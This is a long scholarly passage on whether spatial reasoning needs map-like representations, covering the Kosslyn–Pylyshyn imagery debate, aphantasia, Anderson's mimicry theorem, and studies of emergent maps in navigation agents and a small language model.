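Brain tissue can represent space through its own physical layout. About half of the visual areas in a monkey's cortex are topographic, meaning that they preserve the layout of the retina. The largest, Area 17, is also topographic in people. The centre of gaze projects to the back of this area, and points farther from the centre project progressively farther forward.

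Kosslyn (2005), in *Mental Images and the Brain*, groups these areas as a "visual buffer". In his model, long-term memories of shapes are stored in higher areas, in a compressed code with no picture-like layout. When someone forms an image, signals travel backwards from those areas and rebuild a spatial pattern in the buffer. He therefore claims that mental images are picture-like but not that stored memories are, so the island could be in some other format until a student imagined it.

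The first evidence came from brain scans that measured blood flow. In 1993 Kosslyn's group had people close their eyes and imagine letters either as small as possible or as large as possible while still fully in view. Small letters produced more blood flow towards the back of Area 17, and large ones produced more about 2 cm farther forward, the same pattern that seeing small and large objects produces. Other laboratories found no such activity. Kosslyn's group suspected the comparison condition, in which participants rested with their eyes closed, and showed that rest activated Area 17 more than listening to instructions did. Subtracting activity at rest could therefore hide the effect of imagery.

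This explained some of the failures but not all. Emmanuel Mellet and colleagues used a listening condition and still found no early visual activity when people imagined a figure built from blocks pointing in various directions. Kosslyn and William Thompson reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that early visual areas tend to be active when a task needs fine details of shape, and tend not to be when it needs only spatial relations. This limits what the research can show about maps, because the best evidence for a display comes from questions about the shapes of letters or the widths of stripes. Keeping track of directions, which is much closer to navigation, may not use the display at all.

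Activity could also be a by-product, like the heat from a lamp. Kosslyn gives three reasons to think it does real work:

- Martha Farah and colleagues estimated how wide and how tall a patient's mental images could be, before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, where the early visual areas are. The width shrank by about half, and the height didn't change. This is what the layout predicts, because each lobe handles one side of the visual field, while both cover it from top to bottom.
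- Kosslyn's group used magnetic pulses to disrupt Area 17 in healthy volunteers. Immediately afterwards, the volunteers were worse at comparing sets of stripes, by a similar amount whether they saw the stripes or imagined them.
- Among 16 people who judged imagined letters, those with less blood flow in Area 17 tended to respond more slowly.

The correlation is the weakest of these findings, because many things can slow people's responses. The magnetic pulses give the most direct evidence that Area 17 takes part, but they don't show that its spatial layout matters. The surgery comes closer to showing this, because damage on one side removed one side of the image. Pylyshyn replied that the patient had lived with her narrowed vision for nearly a year before the imagery tests, so when the experimenters asked her to imagine how things would look, she may have imagined how they now looked to her.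 That is possible, but it doesn't explain the magnetic pulse results well, because those subjects had no such period to get used to altered vision.

Pylyshyn had a sharper criticism of the results for large and small images. The theory can explain why people find details more easily in a large image only if that image activates a larger area of cortex, with more room for detail. The scans showed activity in a different place, not a larger area. Something in the brain has to change when an imagined letter grows, and locating the change doesn't explain why the letter becomes easier to read.

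Pylyshyn also argued that the visual cortex is the wrong kind of display for the images people report. Its pattern of activity is flat, moves with the eyes and covers only what is in view. His entry on imagery for the *Oxford Companion to the Mind* notes that people can imagine a scene all the way round them, with objects in fixed places in the room. They can also scan and rotate images in depth as readily as across a flat picture, yet nobody has found a three-dimensional display in the brain. People also don't seem to read their images as they read a display. They can read the letters of a written word in any order, but struggle to do this with an imagined word. Another of his examples is a drawing of two identical parallelograms, one above the other, with their matching corners joined. People see a cube when the drawing is on paper, but usually don't when they imagine it.

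Kosslyn's group answered that the display is only one part of a larger system. Areas in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head, represent where things are and can supply the third dimension. Images also fade quickly and are already organised into parts, which could explain why people have trouble finding new shapes in them. This is reasonable as a theory of the brain, but it weakens the original argument. If the parietal lobe explains why scanning to something farther away in depth takes longer, it might also explain why scanning farther across the island takes longer. The scanning times would then no longer be evidence for a display in the visual cortex.

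People blind from birth produce most of the classic imagery results, including those on reaction times. Pylyshyn took this to mean that the experiments measure a general spatial ability rather than a visual one. But Aries Arditi and colleagues found a difference in 1988. When people blind from birth pointed to the left and right edges of an imagined object, they didn't bring their hands closer together as the object got farther away. Kosslyn's group concluded that blind participants had spatial images but no visual ones. The result also fits Pylyshyn's simpler explanation, that people who have never seen anything don't know that distant objects look smaller.

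### People without mental pictures

In *The heterogeneity of mental representation* (2015), Joel Pearson and Kosslyn declared the debate over. They argued that evidence from the visual cortex was now good enough to show that people can use depictive representations as well as language-like ones, and that researchers should move on to describing all the formats people use. Even if they are right about what people can do, people could still do much of their spatial reasoning in other formats, and the argument from scanning times would still be flawed.

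The same year, the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues gave the name aphantasia to a lifelong inability to form mental pictures. In 1883 Francis Galton had asked people to picture their breakfast table and, as Pylyshyn recounts, was surprised by how many said they had no such images. People with aphantasia can often do imagery tasks without great difficulty, which would be unexpected if the tasks depended on conscious pictures. *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia linked to differences in cognitive strategies* (Kay, Keogh and Pearson, 2024) found that they took longer than other people but made fewer errors. Their times still rose with the angle of rotation, although they tended to report working through the problem analytically rather than turning a whole object in the mind. A straight-line increase in response time with angle is therefore compatible with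 having no conscious image to turn.

One explanation is that people with aphantasia do form images but aren't conscious of them. Michel, Morales and colleagues defend this idea in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (2025), comparing the condition to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. Chang, Zhang and colleagues provide some support in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025). They could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex (Area 17) which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, about as well as they could for other people. But a decoder trained on activity during seeing worked only for people with ordinary imagery. So in people with aphantasia, the cortex carried information about the pattern, but apparently not in the form it uses for vision. That hardly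 justifies calling it an unconscious picture, because successful decoding doesn't by itself show what format the information is in.

The other explanation is that aphantasia removes images of objects but leaves spatial imagery intact, which fits Kosslyn's own division between the visual buffer and the parietal lobe. Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues, in *Quantifying aphantasia through drawing* (2021), asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they placed the objects they remembered as accurately as anyone else. This seems the better explanation for tasks about layout, though it may not cover every task on which people with aphantasia do well. Each explanation could also be true of different people. Neither the explanation nor the drawing results show what format the layout is represented in. Someone who puts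 the bed and the window in the right places could be relying on coordinates, on a graph of which things stand next to which, or on a few well-chosen sentences.

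## Pylyshyn's case that spatial content needs no display

Besides disputing the experiments, Pylyshyn questioned what a spatial format could explain even if everyone accepted the results. Suppose people do take longer to get from one imagined landmark to another when the distance is greater. Pylyshyn argued that psychologists explain nothing by attributing the extra time to the image's spatial format while denying that the image is physically laid out on the surface of the brain.

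### The functional-space dilemma

The middle position relies on the idea of a functional space, and the usual example is a matrix, a table of cells that a program addresses by row and column. Pylyshyn's argument against it has five steps:

1. A spatial format explains why longer distances take longer only if something fixes which places are adjacent and which places the system must cross to get from one to another.
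2. Nothing in a matrix fixes this. A program can read the cells in any order, so no two cells are adjacent until someone decides to treat them that way.
3. A theorist who uses a matrix must therefore either add a rule about the order in which the program visits the cells, or treat the matrix as a model of a real surface.
4. If the theorist adds a rule, the same rule could be added to any other format, including a list of sentences. The rule then explains the delay, and the matrix doesn't.
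5. If the matrix is a model of a real surface, the theory is that the brain contains a literal display, and it needs evidence that there is one.

On a real surface, the laws of physics require a moving object to pass through the points between its start and its destination, and to take a time equal to the distance divided by its speed.

Pylyshyn illustrates the fourth step with a list of names. Towns A and B are 3 km apart, and P and Q are empty points 1 km and 2 km along the way from A. A program stores four sentences, which state that there is a town at A, nothing at P, nothing at Q and a town at B. It also has a list of the names in the order A, P, Q, B, and a rule that it must move through the list one name at a time. If each move takes 0.2 seconds, the program gets from A to P in 0.2 seconds and from A to B in 0.6. Its times increase linearly with distance, although it contains only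 sentences and a list. Without the rule, it can jump from A to B in one move. Similarly, a program with a matrix takes three moves if it has to step from cell to cell, and one if it can look up row 0, column 3 directly.

Pylyshyn admits that the rule about names is ad hoc, but he thinks it is no more so than the rule about cells. That is true for a single road, but less so in two dimensions. The three-town grid has 20 cells, which make 190 pairs, and the way from A to C passes through different cells from the way from A to B. Bare names might need a separate list for nearly every pair, whereas a program with a matrix needs only one short rule: change the row or column number by one. But that rule works just as well on sentences that contain coordinates, such as "there is a town at row 0, column 3", so its brevity comes from the coordinates and not from the array.

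Pylyshyn argues that a matrix seems much more spatial than a list because people are used to drawing matrices as tables, including the empty cells, and easily slip from thinking about the data structure to thinking about the drawing.

### Kosslyn's defence

In a 1994 passage that Pylyshyn quotes at length, Kosslyn wrote that the points of an array function as if they were arranged in space only because of how a program reads and processes them. His theory therefore covers both the array and the processes that use it. If those processes are a fixed part of the mind, they can supply the adjacency that the array lacks.

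Every theory of the mind has to propose some mechanisms, and a proposed mechanism is justified by predicting results that it wasn't designed to fit. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) tried to show that theirs did this. They compared a mental image to the display that a computer generates on a cathode-ray tube screen from data stored in a more abstract form. Small details are hard to make out on such a screen, so they should also be hard to make out in a small mental image. Kosslyn had found in 1975 that people took longer to "see" the parts of an animal when they imagined it small.

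A list of facts might produce the same delay if people call more of an animal's features to mind when asked for a larger image. Kosslyn's group tested this with features such as a cat's claws, which are more closely associated with cats, and its head, which is bigger. People who consulted an image found the head faster, while people not told to form an image confirmed the claws faster. The image group's result is hard to explain with a list that puts the most strongly associated features first.

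The experiment also shows that Pylyshyn exaggerates when he claims that a functional space can have any property one likes. An array with a limited number of cells has limited resolution, whatever rule the program follows. But limited resolution doesn't determine which cells the program has to cross, and other formats, such as coordinates stored to the nearest kilometre, also lose small differences.

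Kosslyn also replies that a depiction has to specify things that a description can omit, such as a size and an orientation for every shape. Pylyshyn answers that many such requirements come from the task. Someone who imagines a melody has to imagine a definite number of notes, because a melody consists of notes. Someone who imagines seeing a printed letter B has to make it a capital or a small letter, because they would see one or the other. He adds that remembered images can leave details unspecified in ways that no picture can. The argument about size and orientation therefore depends on whether people can ever form an image that leaves these unspecified, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this without already knowing the image's format.

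### Imagery without arrays

Geoffrey Hinton was more specific about what could replace the array. His *Imagery without arrays*, a commentary published alongside the article by Kosslyn and colleagues, proposes a structured description in which nodes stand for objects or their parts and labelled links give the spatial relations between them in three dimensions.

These relations are of two kinds. Intrinsic relations, such as the position of an arm relative to the body, hold between the parts of a scene. Projective relations give the position and orientation of each part relative to the viewer. Memory mostly needs the intrinsic ones, because they stay the same when the viewer moves. On this theory, forming an image means choosing a viewpoint on one part of the scene, then using the intrinsic relations to work out the projective relations of the other parts.

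For the three towns, the stored links would be "B is 3 km east of A" and "C is 4 km north of B". Suppose someone imagines looking down on the country with A at the point (0, 0). The first link puts B at (3, 0), and the second puts C at (3, 4). The system can then compute the relation between C and A, which neither link contains, by subtracting one position from the other. It does this without filling in an array or using the grid's 17 empty cells.

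Hinton could also explain why small images are hard to inspect. Suppose the system stores each position in the imagined view with an error of up to 1 unit. If a cat's eye is at 10 and its ear at 14, the difference between them is 4, give or take 2, so the ear is clearly to the right. If the imagined cat shrinks to a tenth of its size, the positions become 1 and 1.4. The difference is then 0.4, give or take 2, and the system can't determine which is on the right. Enlarging the image helps because the system can recalculate the positions from the intrinsic relations, which haven't changed. By contrast, Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz's computer simulation of imagery used two arrays, a sharp one and a blurred one, to make details vanish and reappear. Hinton wondered why the program didn't just use the sharp one.

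Pylyshyn's evidence against arrays comes from figures that people can divide up in more than one way. In one example, people imagine two equilateral triangles of the same size, one upright and the other upside down with its tip on the middle of the first one's base, and count the parallelograms. They often find the small diamond in the middle but have much more trouble seeing the two larger parallelograms, which slant in opposite directions. On paper these are easy to find. An array would hold the same pattern of filled cells however the person had first described the figure, so the description shouldn't matter so much. People can also easily imagine the two triangles moving apart vertically, but they find it hard to imagine the parallelograms moving apart sideways until they think of the figure as made of parallelograms.

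A defender of arrays can reply, as Kosslyn's group later argued, that images fade and people have to keep redrawing them from their descriptions. Hinton's theory allows an imagined object to turn gradually, but he admitted that it didn't explain why gradual changes should be easier than sudden ones.

Even so, "map-like" can mean having an array or display, or having positions in a shared frame, and Pylyshyn's proposal includes only the second. The system works out those positions when it needs them. In the terms introduced earlier, the memory is a cognitive graph and the image is a temporary coordinate code. Someone could therefore accept everything Pylyshyn wrote about functional space and still think that people reason about layout with coordinates.

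### Borrowing space from the room

Pylyshyn argues that people can treat images much like things laid out in front of them, even if images have no space of their own, by borrowing the space from whatever they are perceiving at the time. In many experiments, participants look at a screen or a wall while they imagine something on it, and he suggests that they merely think of each imagined item as being where some visible thing is. They do this with what he calls visual indexes, which let a thought refer to a visible thing as "this" or "that" without describing it.

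Someone imagining the island on a wall could think of the church as being at a particular speck and the beach as being beside a particular corner. Shifting attention from the church to the beach then means shifting it from a real speck to a real corner, which takes longer if they are farther apart. The wall also supplies geometry, so a person who has matched three landmarks to three specks in a straight line can see which landmark is in the middle without working it out. The proposal avoids the dilemma because it uses a real surface outside the head.

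Pylyshyn uses this idea to reinterpret two well-known experiments. In 1978 Podgorny and Shepard showed people a simple figure on a grid, such as the letter F, and asked whether a dot fell on it or beside it. People answered faster when the dot was on the figure, and faster still when it was at a corner rather than in the middle of a stroke. When they only imagined the figure on the grid, their times followed a very similar pattern. The pattern would be the same if they had just paid attention to the rows and columns that the F would occupy, so it need not mean that they saw something like a picture there. Martha Farah tested this with similar displays and faint spots of light. Telling people to attend to a letter-shaped region improved their detection of spots there more than telling them to imagine the letter did. So attention is enough to produce such effects, though people who form images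 may be doing something else as well.

When people wear prisms that shift their view to one side, they miss what they reach for. With practice they correct the error, and when the prisms come off they miss in the opposite direction. In a 1979 experiment, Ronald Finke hid people's hands from view and had them imagine the hand in a series of places taken from the errors of someone who had actually worn prisms. Their reaching adapted in a similar way, though less strongly, and showed similar after-effects. The adaptation followed the imagined position even when Finke told them their hand was somewhere else.

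Tacit knowledge can't easily explain that last result, since people's beliefs about their own hand made no difference. Pylyshyn appeals to attention instead. Adaptation seems to depend on a conflict between where people feel their hand is and where their attention places it. In other experiments, people adapted almost as well when they could see only a point of light fixed to the hand. Finke's participants looked towards a real place and pretended that their hand was there, which would create the conflict without any picture of a hand.

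An obvious objection is that people can also imagine the island in the dark or with their eyes closed. Pylyshyn has two answers. One is that the system needs to remember only a few locations, so it might keep using the specks on the wall briefly after the person stops looking. The other, from his entry in the *Oxford Companion to the Mind*, is that "this" and "that" can also pick out things a person hears or feels, including the positions of their own limbs. His book *Seeing and Visualizing* has one section on scanning without a visible surface and another on the space of bodily sensation and movement. In *Things and Places* (2007), he extends the idea to thought in general, which he says seems spatial because people attach their thoughts to things they perceive around them.

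Pylyshyn also reports that people can smoothly follow a slowly moving object with their eyes, but not an object they only imagine. When they reach for an imagined object, the speed and height of the hand and the opening of the grip resemble those of someone miming. These findings fit the idea that mental images have no space of their own for the eyes and hands to use. But Pylyshyn thinks the system guiding these movements responds only to signals from the eyes. If so, it would not respond to a mental image, whatever the image's format.

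The larger problem with borrowed space is that people must already know the layout to choose the right marks. Someone who matches towns A, B and C to three marks on a wall will get correct directions only if the marks form the right triangle, and nothing on the wall shows which marks to pick. Visual indexes could explain how people keep a remembered layout steady and notice new relations in it, but not how they store the layout in the first place. The proposal is also hard to test, because nobody can switch off a person's sense of their own body. If an image can borrow space from anything a person perceives, almost any result is compatible with the proposal. Pylyshyn made much the same complaint about functional space.

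### The null hypothesis and Anderson's theorem

Pylyshyn's overall position was a "null hypothesis" that people who reason with images use "the same form of representation and the same processes" as in any other reasoning. Only the content is special, because it includes how things would look. He meant the hypothesis to apply at the level of detail needed to explain imagery experiments, so it doesn't rule out every difference in the brain. He called it provisional and didn't believe it in his "heart of hearts", but he thought every account of what makes imagery different had serious flaws.

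Pylyshyn's null hypothesis is a reasonable way to make his opponents state their theories clearly. It is weaker as a conclusion, because the failure of existing accounts of imagery doesn't show that there is nothing to account for. The argument about functional space doesn't need the null hypothesis. Hinton rejected arrays but still thought that forming an image involved adding a special kind of information, about viewpoint.

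Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that measurements of behaviour could never refute the null hypothesis. He reasoned that experiments test a format only in combination with the processes that use it, so a theorist can always make up for a change of format by changing the processes.

He proved a version of this. Suppose that a theory has three parts: E turns a stimulus into an internal state, T turns one internal state into another, and D turns an internal state into a response. Take a second format that preserves every distinction the first one makes, and let f be a procedure that translates states of the first format into states of the second, with f⁻¹ translating them back. Now define the parts of a rival theory as

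E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

Each rival process translates back into the first format where it needs to, does what the original process did, and translates the result if it is another internal state. The translations cancel out, so the two theories give the same response to every stimulus:

D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S)))

The rival theory can also take the same number of steps as the original, so it can match the original's reaction times if its basic operations are fast enough to leave time for the translations. Anderson thought that showing they were too slow would require knowledge of the brain that nobody had.

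In practice the rival theory may not have to translate anything. In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. One model stores the letter R as a matrix of ones and zeros, turns the matrix through a small angle at each step until it is upright, and compares it with a stored R. The other describes the R as six line segments, with their lengths, the angles between them, and the directions of the main points from the letter's axis. At each step it changes only the numbers for those directions. Both models take longer when the letter is tilted further. Anderson thought that changing a number gradually was no more arbitrary than turning a matrix gradually, and he found the second model more plausible.

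This strongly supports the fourth step of Pylyshyn's argument, that a theorist could do with sentences whatever they can do with an array. But it also means that a theory with pictures and words can mimic one with abstract propositions, so Pylyshyn's own experiments can't establish that imagery uses the same format as other thought.

Several people thought Anderson had claimed too much, and Pylyshyn published his own critique in 1979. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem didn't support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He called it a fallacy to treat a propositional model as equally credible just because it could account for the data that supported an image model. That seems right, especially if the rival theory was built afterwards by translating the successful one, because it then made no independent predictions.

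The requirement to preserve every distinction also excludes some pairs of formats. Philip Johnson-Laird, in another commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, gave the example of a cup that is to the right of a saucer, which is to the left of a plate. The cup could be between the saucer and the plate, or beyond the plate. A sentence can leave this open, but an array with one position for each object must place the cup in one of the two locations, with no sign that the other was possible. A theory with only one stored array therefore can't mimic a theory with a stored sentence. It would need both arrays, marked as alternatives.

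Anderson accepted that other kinds of evidence might help, including simplicity, efficiency and "decisive physiological data". He wrote that opening the brain and watching it work on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the matter, but he didn't expect researchers to be able to do this.

### What diagrams make cheap

The comparison between arrays and lists is less favourable to Pylyshyn when it comes to efficiency. Two formats that can give the same answers may not take the same effort to do so. In a puzzle from *Seeing and Visualizing*, a rectangle has a diagonal from its top left corner to its bottom right corner, and a second line runs from the bottom left corner to the middle of the right-hand side. Does the second line cross the diagonal above or below the diagonal's midpoint?

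Anyone who makes the drawing can see the answer. Someone with only coordinates has to find an equation for each line. If the rectangle's width and height both count as 1, the equations are

y = 1 − x

y = x/2

These are both true when x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, so the lines cross below the midpoint. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Simon compared coordinates with a drawing in a similar puzzle. Both contain enough information to find the crossing point, but a solver using coordinates has to solve two simultaneous equations, while a solver using a drawing can scan the lines and notice where they meet.

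Larkin and Simon traced such differences to searching for relevant facts, recognising them, and drawing conclusions from them, and found the biggest differences in search and recognition. The facts needed for one step are often next to each other in a diagram but may be far apart in a plain list, which takes longer to search as it grows. A geometry problem might involve two parallel lines and a third line that crosses them. The eight resulting angles aren't mentioned in the text, but anyone who draws the lines also draws the angles and can see which ones match.

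"Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words" defines a diagram as a data structure that indexes information by its location in two dimensions. Someone could make one by attaching a pair of coordinates to every sentence in a list, provided that the program can then go to a location and get everything stored there. This is a functional space, and its advantage over the same sentences in a single sequence is that the program doesn't have to search the list. Pylyshyn is right that a theorist could add the index to sentences, but adding it changes what the system can do with little computation. The choice of format and access therefore leads to different predictions about effort.

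A diagram's advantage still depends on the processes that use it. Larkin and Simon point out that physics students who don't know how to draw conclusions from diagrams will find them largely useless. When a diagram is on paper, the reader's eyes do much of the searching and recognising with no apparent effort. Inside a head or a computer, something else has to do that work, so an inference that is easy on paper may take a lot of processing in an internal array.

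### What carries over to trained networks

Pylyshyn and his critics were arguing about people, so applying the functional-space argument to trained networks is an inference from what they wrote. The main difference is that a trained network's wiring and weights determine which states can follow which, so nobody has to stipulate this.

A network could have one unit for each of the 20 cells in the three-town grid, with each unit receiving signals only from the units for the cells directly north, south, east and west of it. A signal from A would take seven steps to reach C, and it would never arrive if an experimenter cut the two connections into C. As in the blind navigator's memory, the physical order of the units doesn't matter. This network is a functional space with a real adjacency that explains the delay. Hinton similarly suggested that each cell of Kosslyn and Shwartz's array should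 have been a processor with access only to its neighbours, though he thought this would create other problems.

So the third step of Pylyshyn's argument leaves out the possibility that the adjacency comes from the way a system is built, without a theorist's rule or a surface. He might not object, since he thought the real question was whether the architecture of imagery includes the geometry of space. By architecture he meant whatever in the mind doesn't change directly when a person learns a fact or forms a new goal. The imagined network's architecture does include that geometry, or at least the geometry of walking along rows and columns. The dilemma still shows that the connections explain the delay, and that a list of 20 numbers with no connections would not.

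Most networks have no such wiring. In the memory of the blind navigator that Wijmans and colleagues trained, any unit can influence any other at the next step, so if some places are "next to" others, the trained weights must make them so. If a researcher plotted the memory's activations and found that neighbouring places in a house had similar ones, that would be like finding the matrix without the rule, because the similarity wouldn't show whether the network passes through the states in between or jumps straight from one to another. Where engineers have built a grid into a network's memory, they have chosen the adjacency themselves, so the grid doesn't show what training would have produced without it.

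The blind navigator also borrows a frame of reference from its inputs, much as Pylyshyn's subject borrows one from the wall. At every step it receives its own position and the position of its goal, measured from where it started. An agent that can keep consulting its surroundings may need to store much less of their layout than its success suggests.

Anderson's theorem applies to networks when researchers look only at the networks' behavior. But the internal evidence he didn't expect to get from brains is easy to collect from a network, because a researcher can record every activation and change any of them. Even with this evidence, a researcher still has to identify both the representation and the process that reads it, as Anderson argued, because a set of activations counts as an array or a description only in relation to that process.

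The claim that spatial reasoners must have maps can mean three things, and Pylyshyn's argument defeats the strict version, that no other format would work. A system can use sentences and suitable rules to give correct answers about layout, and even to reproduce the delays that suggested a display. It may have to compute some coordinates along the way, as Hinton's system does, but it needs neither a display nor an array. The argument doesn't defeat the practical claim that other formats are too inefficient, and Larkin and Simon's work gives that claim some support. It also doesn't settle whether training tends to produce maps, since training could usually produce them even if other formats would work.

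## Navigating networks that develop maps

"Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents" provides the best-known evidence that training tends to produce maps. It reports that maps emerged in the memory of agents trained to navigate without vision.

### A memory of a thousand steps

Wijmans and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no camera, because an agent that can see might steer by landmarks. Theirs could find a wall only by bumping into it. The simulator tracked the agent's position by adding up its movements, a process called path integration, so the agent had to discover only the layout of the building.

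The agent trained for about two billion steps in 483 virtual buildings and was then tested in 18 new ones, with goals up to 30 metres away. It stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 95.1% of trials. Its routes were far from the shortest possible, averaging 62.9% on a measure that divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route and counts failures as zero.

Following walls doesn't explain this score. A simple rule for robots is to head straight for the goal, follow any wall in the way until it ends, and then head for the goal again. The researchers gave an agent using this rule an unfair advantage by telling it whether to turn left or right at each wall. The agent always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46%.

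To measure how far back the agent's memory reached, the researchers emptied it at every step and rebuilt it from only the most recent inputs. With just the latest input, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about the last 1,000 steps, in which the agent typically travelled 89 metres. This figure is rough because rebuilding the memory puts the agent in situations it never met in training. But when the researchers trained new agents with a fixed memory limit, even those with 256 steps, the longest limit practical for training, performed worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

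### Transplanting the memory

An agent with a long memory could still be storing a route rather than a map of the building. Wijmans and colleagues adapted a test from Emil Menzel's 1973 work with chimpanzees. In Menzel's experiment, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden, and the chimpanzee later collected the food by a shorter route.

In their version, a blind agent travelled from its start to its goal. They copied the final contents of its memory into a second blind agent, which had learned to use such memories but had never been in that building, and put the second agent at the start. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

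The transplanted memory accounted for only about 13 points of this gain. Second agents that started with an empty memory still reached about 72% efficiency. Part of their lead over the first agent arose because the researchers dropped the 5% of trials in which the first agent had failed. Transplanting the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the same route worked no better than starting with an empty memory, which shows that the useful contents depended on training.

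The transplant helped just as much on the return trip from the goal to the start, so the second agents are very unlikely to have been replaying a list of moves. They saved distance partly by cutting out detours. The researchers labelled a sample of 216 trials by hand and found that 62% contained at least one loop that led nowhere. The average loop took 101 steps. The second agents also crossed floor that the first agents had not. When the first agent's route was inefficient, the second agent's average distance from it was 0.32 metres on the way to the goal and 0.55 metres on the way back. A forward step is 0.25 metres, so in most cases the second agents were probably cutting corners on that route rather than finding new ways through the building.

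### What the decoded floor plan left out

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking where the floor was clear. It had to draw only the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's route. Its score was the clear area shared by the drawn and true plans, divided by the total area marked clear in either plan. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. Two plans that each mark 100 squares as clear would score about 32.5% if they shared 49 of them.

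Part of each plan came from the drawing network, which had seen many floor plans in training. When an agent had followed one wall, the drawing network often added a parallel wall, as in a corridor, though the agent had never touched it. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory was necessary for such predictions but not sufficient.

Detours were largely missing from the memory. When the researchers trained another network to work out where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, it made larger errors for positions on a detour than for those elsewhere on the route. The researchers point out that this partly explains the shortcuts, because a second agent is unlikely to repeat a detour that its memory barely contains.

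The memory therefore seems closer to one of Tolman's narrow strip maps than to a comprehensive one. It may hold a simplified route, with positions in the coordinate frame the simulator supplied and some information about nearby walls. That would be a small coordinate code, but a chain of waypoints joined by distances and directions could support the same behaviour. Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about how the network stores the information. They use "map" for any spatial representation that enables behaviour such as taking shortcuts.

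### Agents that can see

The results are less clear for agents that can see. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera. Plans from the trained agent's memory were more accurate than plans from an untrained network's when clear and blocked squares had equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%), but they shared slightly less area with the real floor plan (40.1% against 42.9%). The researchers suggest that such an agent might keep only a graph of places, because its camera can supply the details when it needs them.

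In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) had already found that sighted agents' activations carried information about which locations the agents could reach, whether their target was visible, and how far they had come from their starting point. An agent could have all this information without a map of the building.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a simulated world of 96 × 96 squares. Each agent saw only the 9 × 11 squares around it, and the layout was new every time. The agents explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. A linear decoder could use the 512 activations in an agent's memory to estimate the agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps in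 the past and in the future.

The researchers had also trained these agents to report their own position at every step, so the apparent map may not have emerged from experience alone. When they removed that task and trained agents on reward alone, the decoder did no better than chance. Those agents did as well as the others in small arenas and worse in large ones.

The foraging agents might still have encoded position in a form that a linear decoder misses. Unlike the blind navigator, which receives its coordinates as an input and needs only to remember what it found where, they had to work out their own position. Reward alone didn't lead them to do so in any way the researchers could detect. In robotics, *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes efficient mapping as a particular challenge for networks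 that have to learn it implicitly while learning to control a robot.

Li and Liu (2025) report more positive results in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*. They trained an agent with a view of 3 × 3 squares on random 10 × 10 mazes and let it keep its memory between attempts at the same maze. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time. When they reduced its memory activations to two or three dimensions, the states often formed a ring. Direction varied around the ring, and distance to the goal sometimes varied from its inner to its outer edge. Disturbing the activations most closely related to the agent's paths doubled the length of those paths and halved its success rate.

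The ring is weak evidence for a map. Li and Liu collected the activations while the agent repeated near-optimal loops, and any memory that repeats the same cycle of states will trace a closed curve, whatever those states represent. A direction and a distance to one goal also locate only that goal, not the many places a map would. The disturbance shows that these activations matter for navigation. But if they formed a map, a suitable change to them should have a more specific effect, such as sending the agent to the wrong corner of the maze.

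### Random walks and shortest paths

The effect of the training task is easier to see when the design of the network stays the same. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, used GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Its world was a 4 × 4 grid of places with meaningless two-letter names. The names changed with every grid, so the model couldn't memorise them. A walk was a text like this:

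ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh

If the next word is NORTH, the place after it must be ab, because the four moves form a square. But the text never states that ab is north of gh, so the model has to combine the moves, just as someone reading the sentences about the three towns has to combine the two legs.

The researchers trained three models:

- The random-walk model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps.
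- The full-tour model received a walk that visited all 16 places once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to write out a shortest path between them.
- The retrained model was a copy of the full-tour model with further training on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in place of the tours.

In the random-walk model, a linear probe predicted each place's coordinates with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and about 0.93 by layer 8. The activation directions for x and y were almost perpendicular, so the model could represent a change in one coordinate with almost no effect on the other.

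In layers 11 and 12, the activations no longer represented places by their coordinates but grouped them by the moves available from each. The four central places, which allow a move in any direction, formed one cluster, while each corner had its own. This grouping is useful just before the model outputs a legal move. It also shows that one network can represent the same places in different formats at different layers.

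The researchers then tested at which layer the model stopped needing the earlier direction words. They set the activations for all past direction words to zero at the input to one layer, leaving the place names and the latest direction intact, and checked whether the model could still complete loops like the square above. For loops of four to twelve steps, it almost always failed when they did this in the early layers and always succeeded when they did it at layer 8 or later. The model must therefore have moved the information it needed from the direction words to the activations of other words by layer 8. For a single step out and back, it could do without the earlier direction word by layer 2.

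Baumgartner and colleagues also found a reusable code for directions in layer 1. When they copied the activation for a direction word from one walk into another, the model named the place in the copied direction in 97.4% of trials. In this respect, the early part of the model resembles a structured description, with the same state standing for "east" wherever it occurs, while the middle layers resemble a coordinate code.

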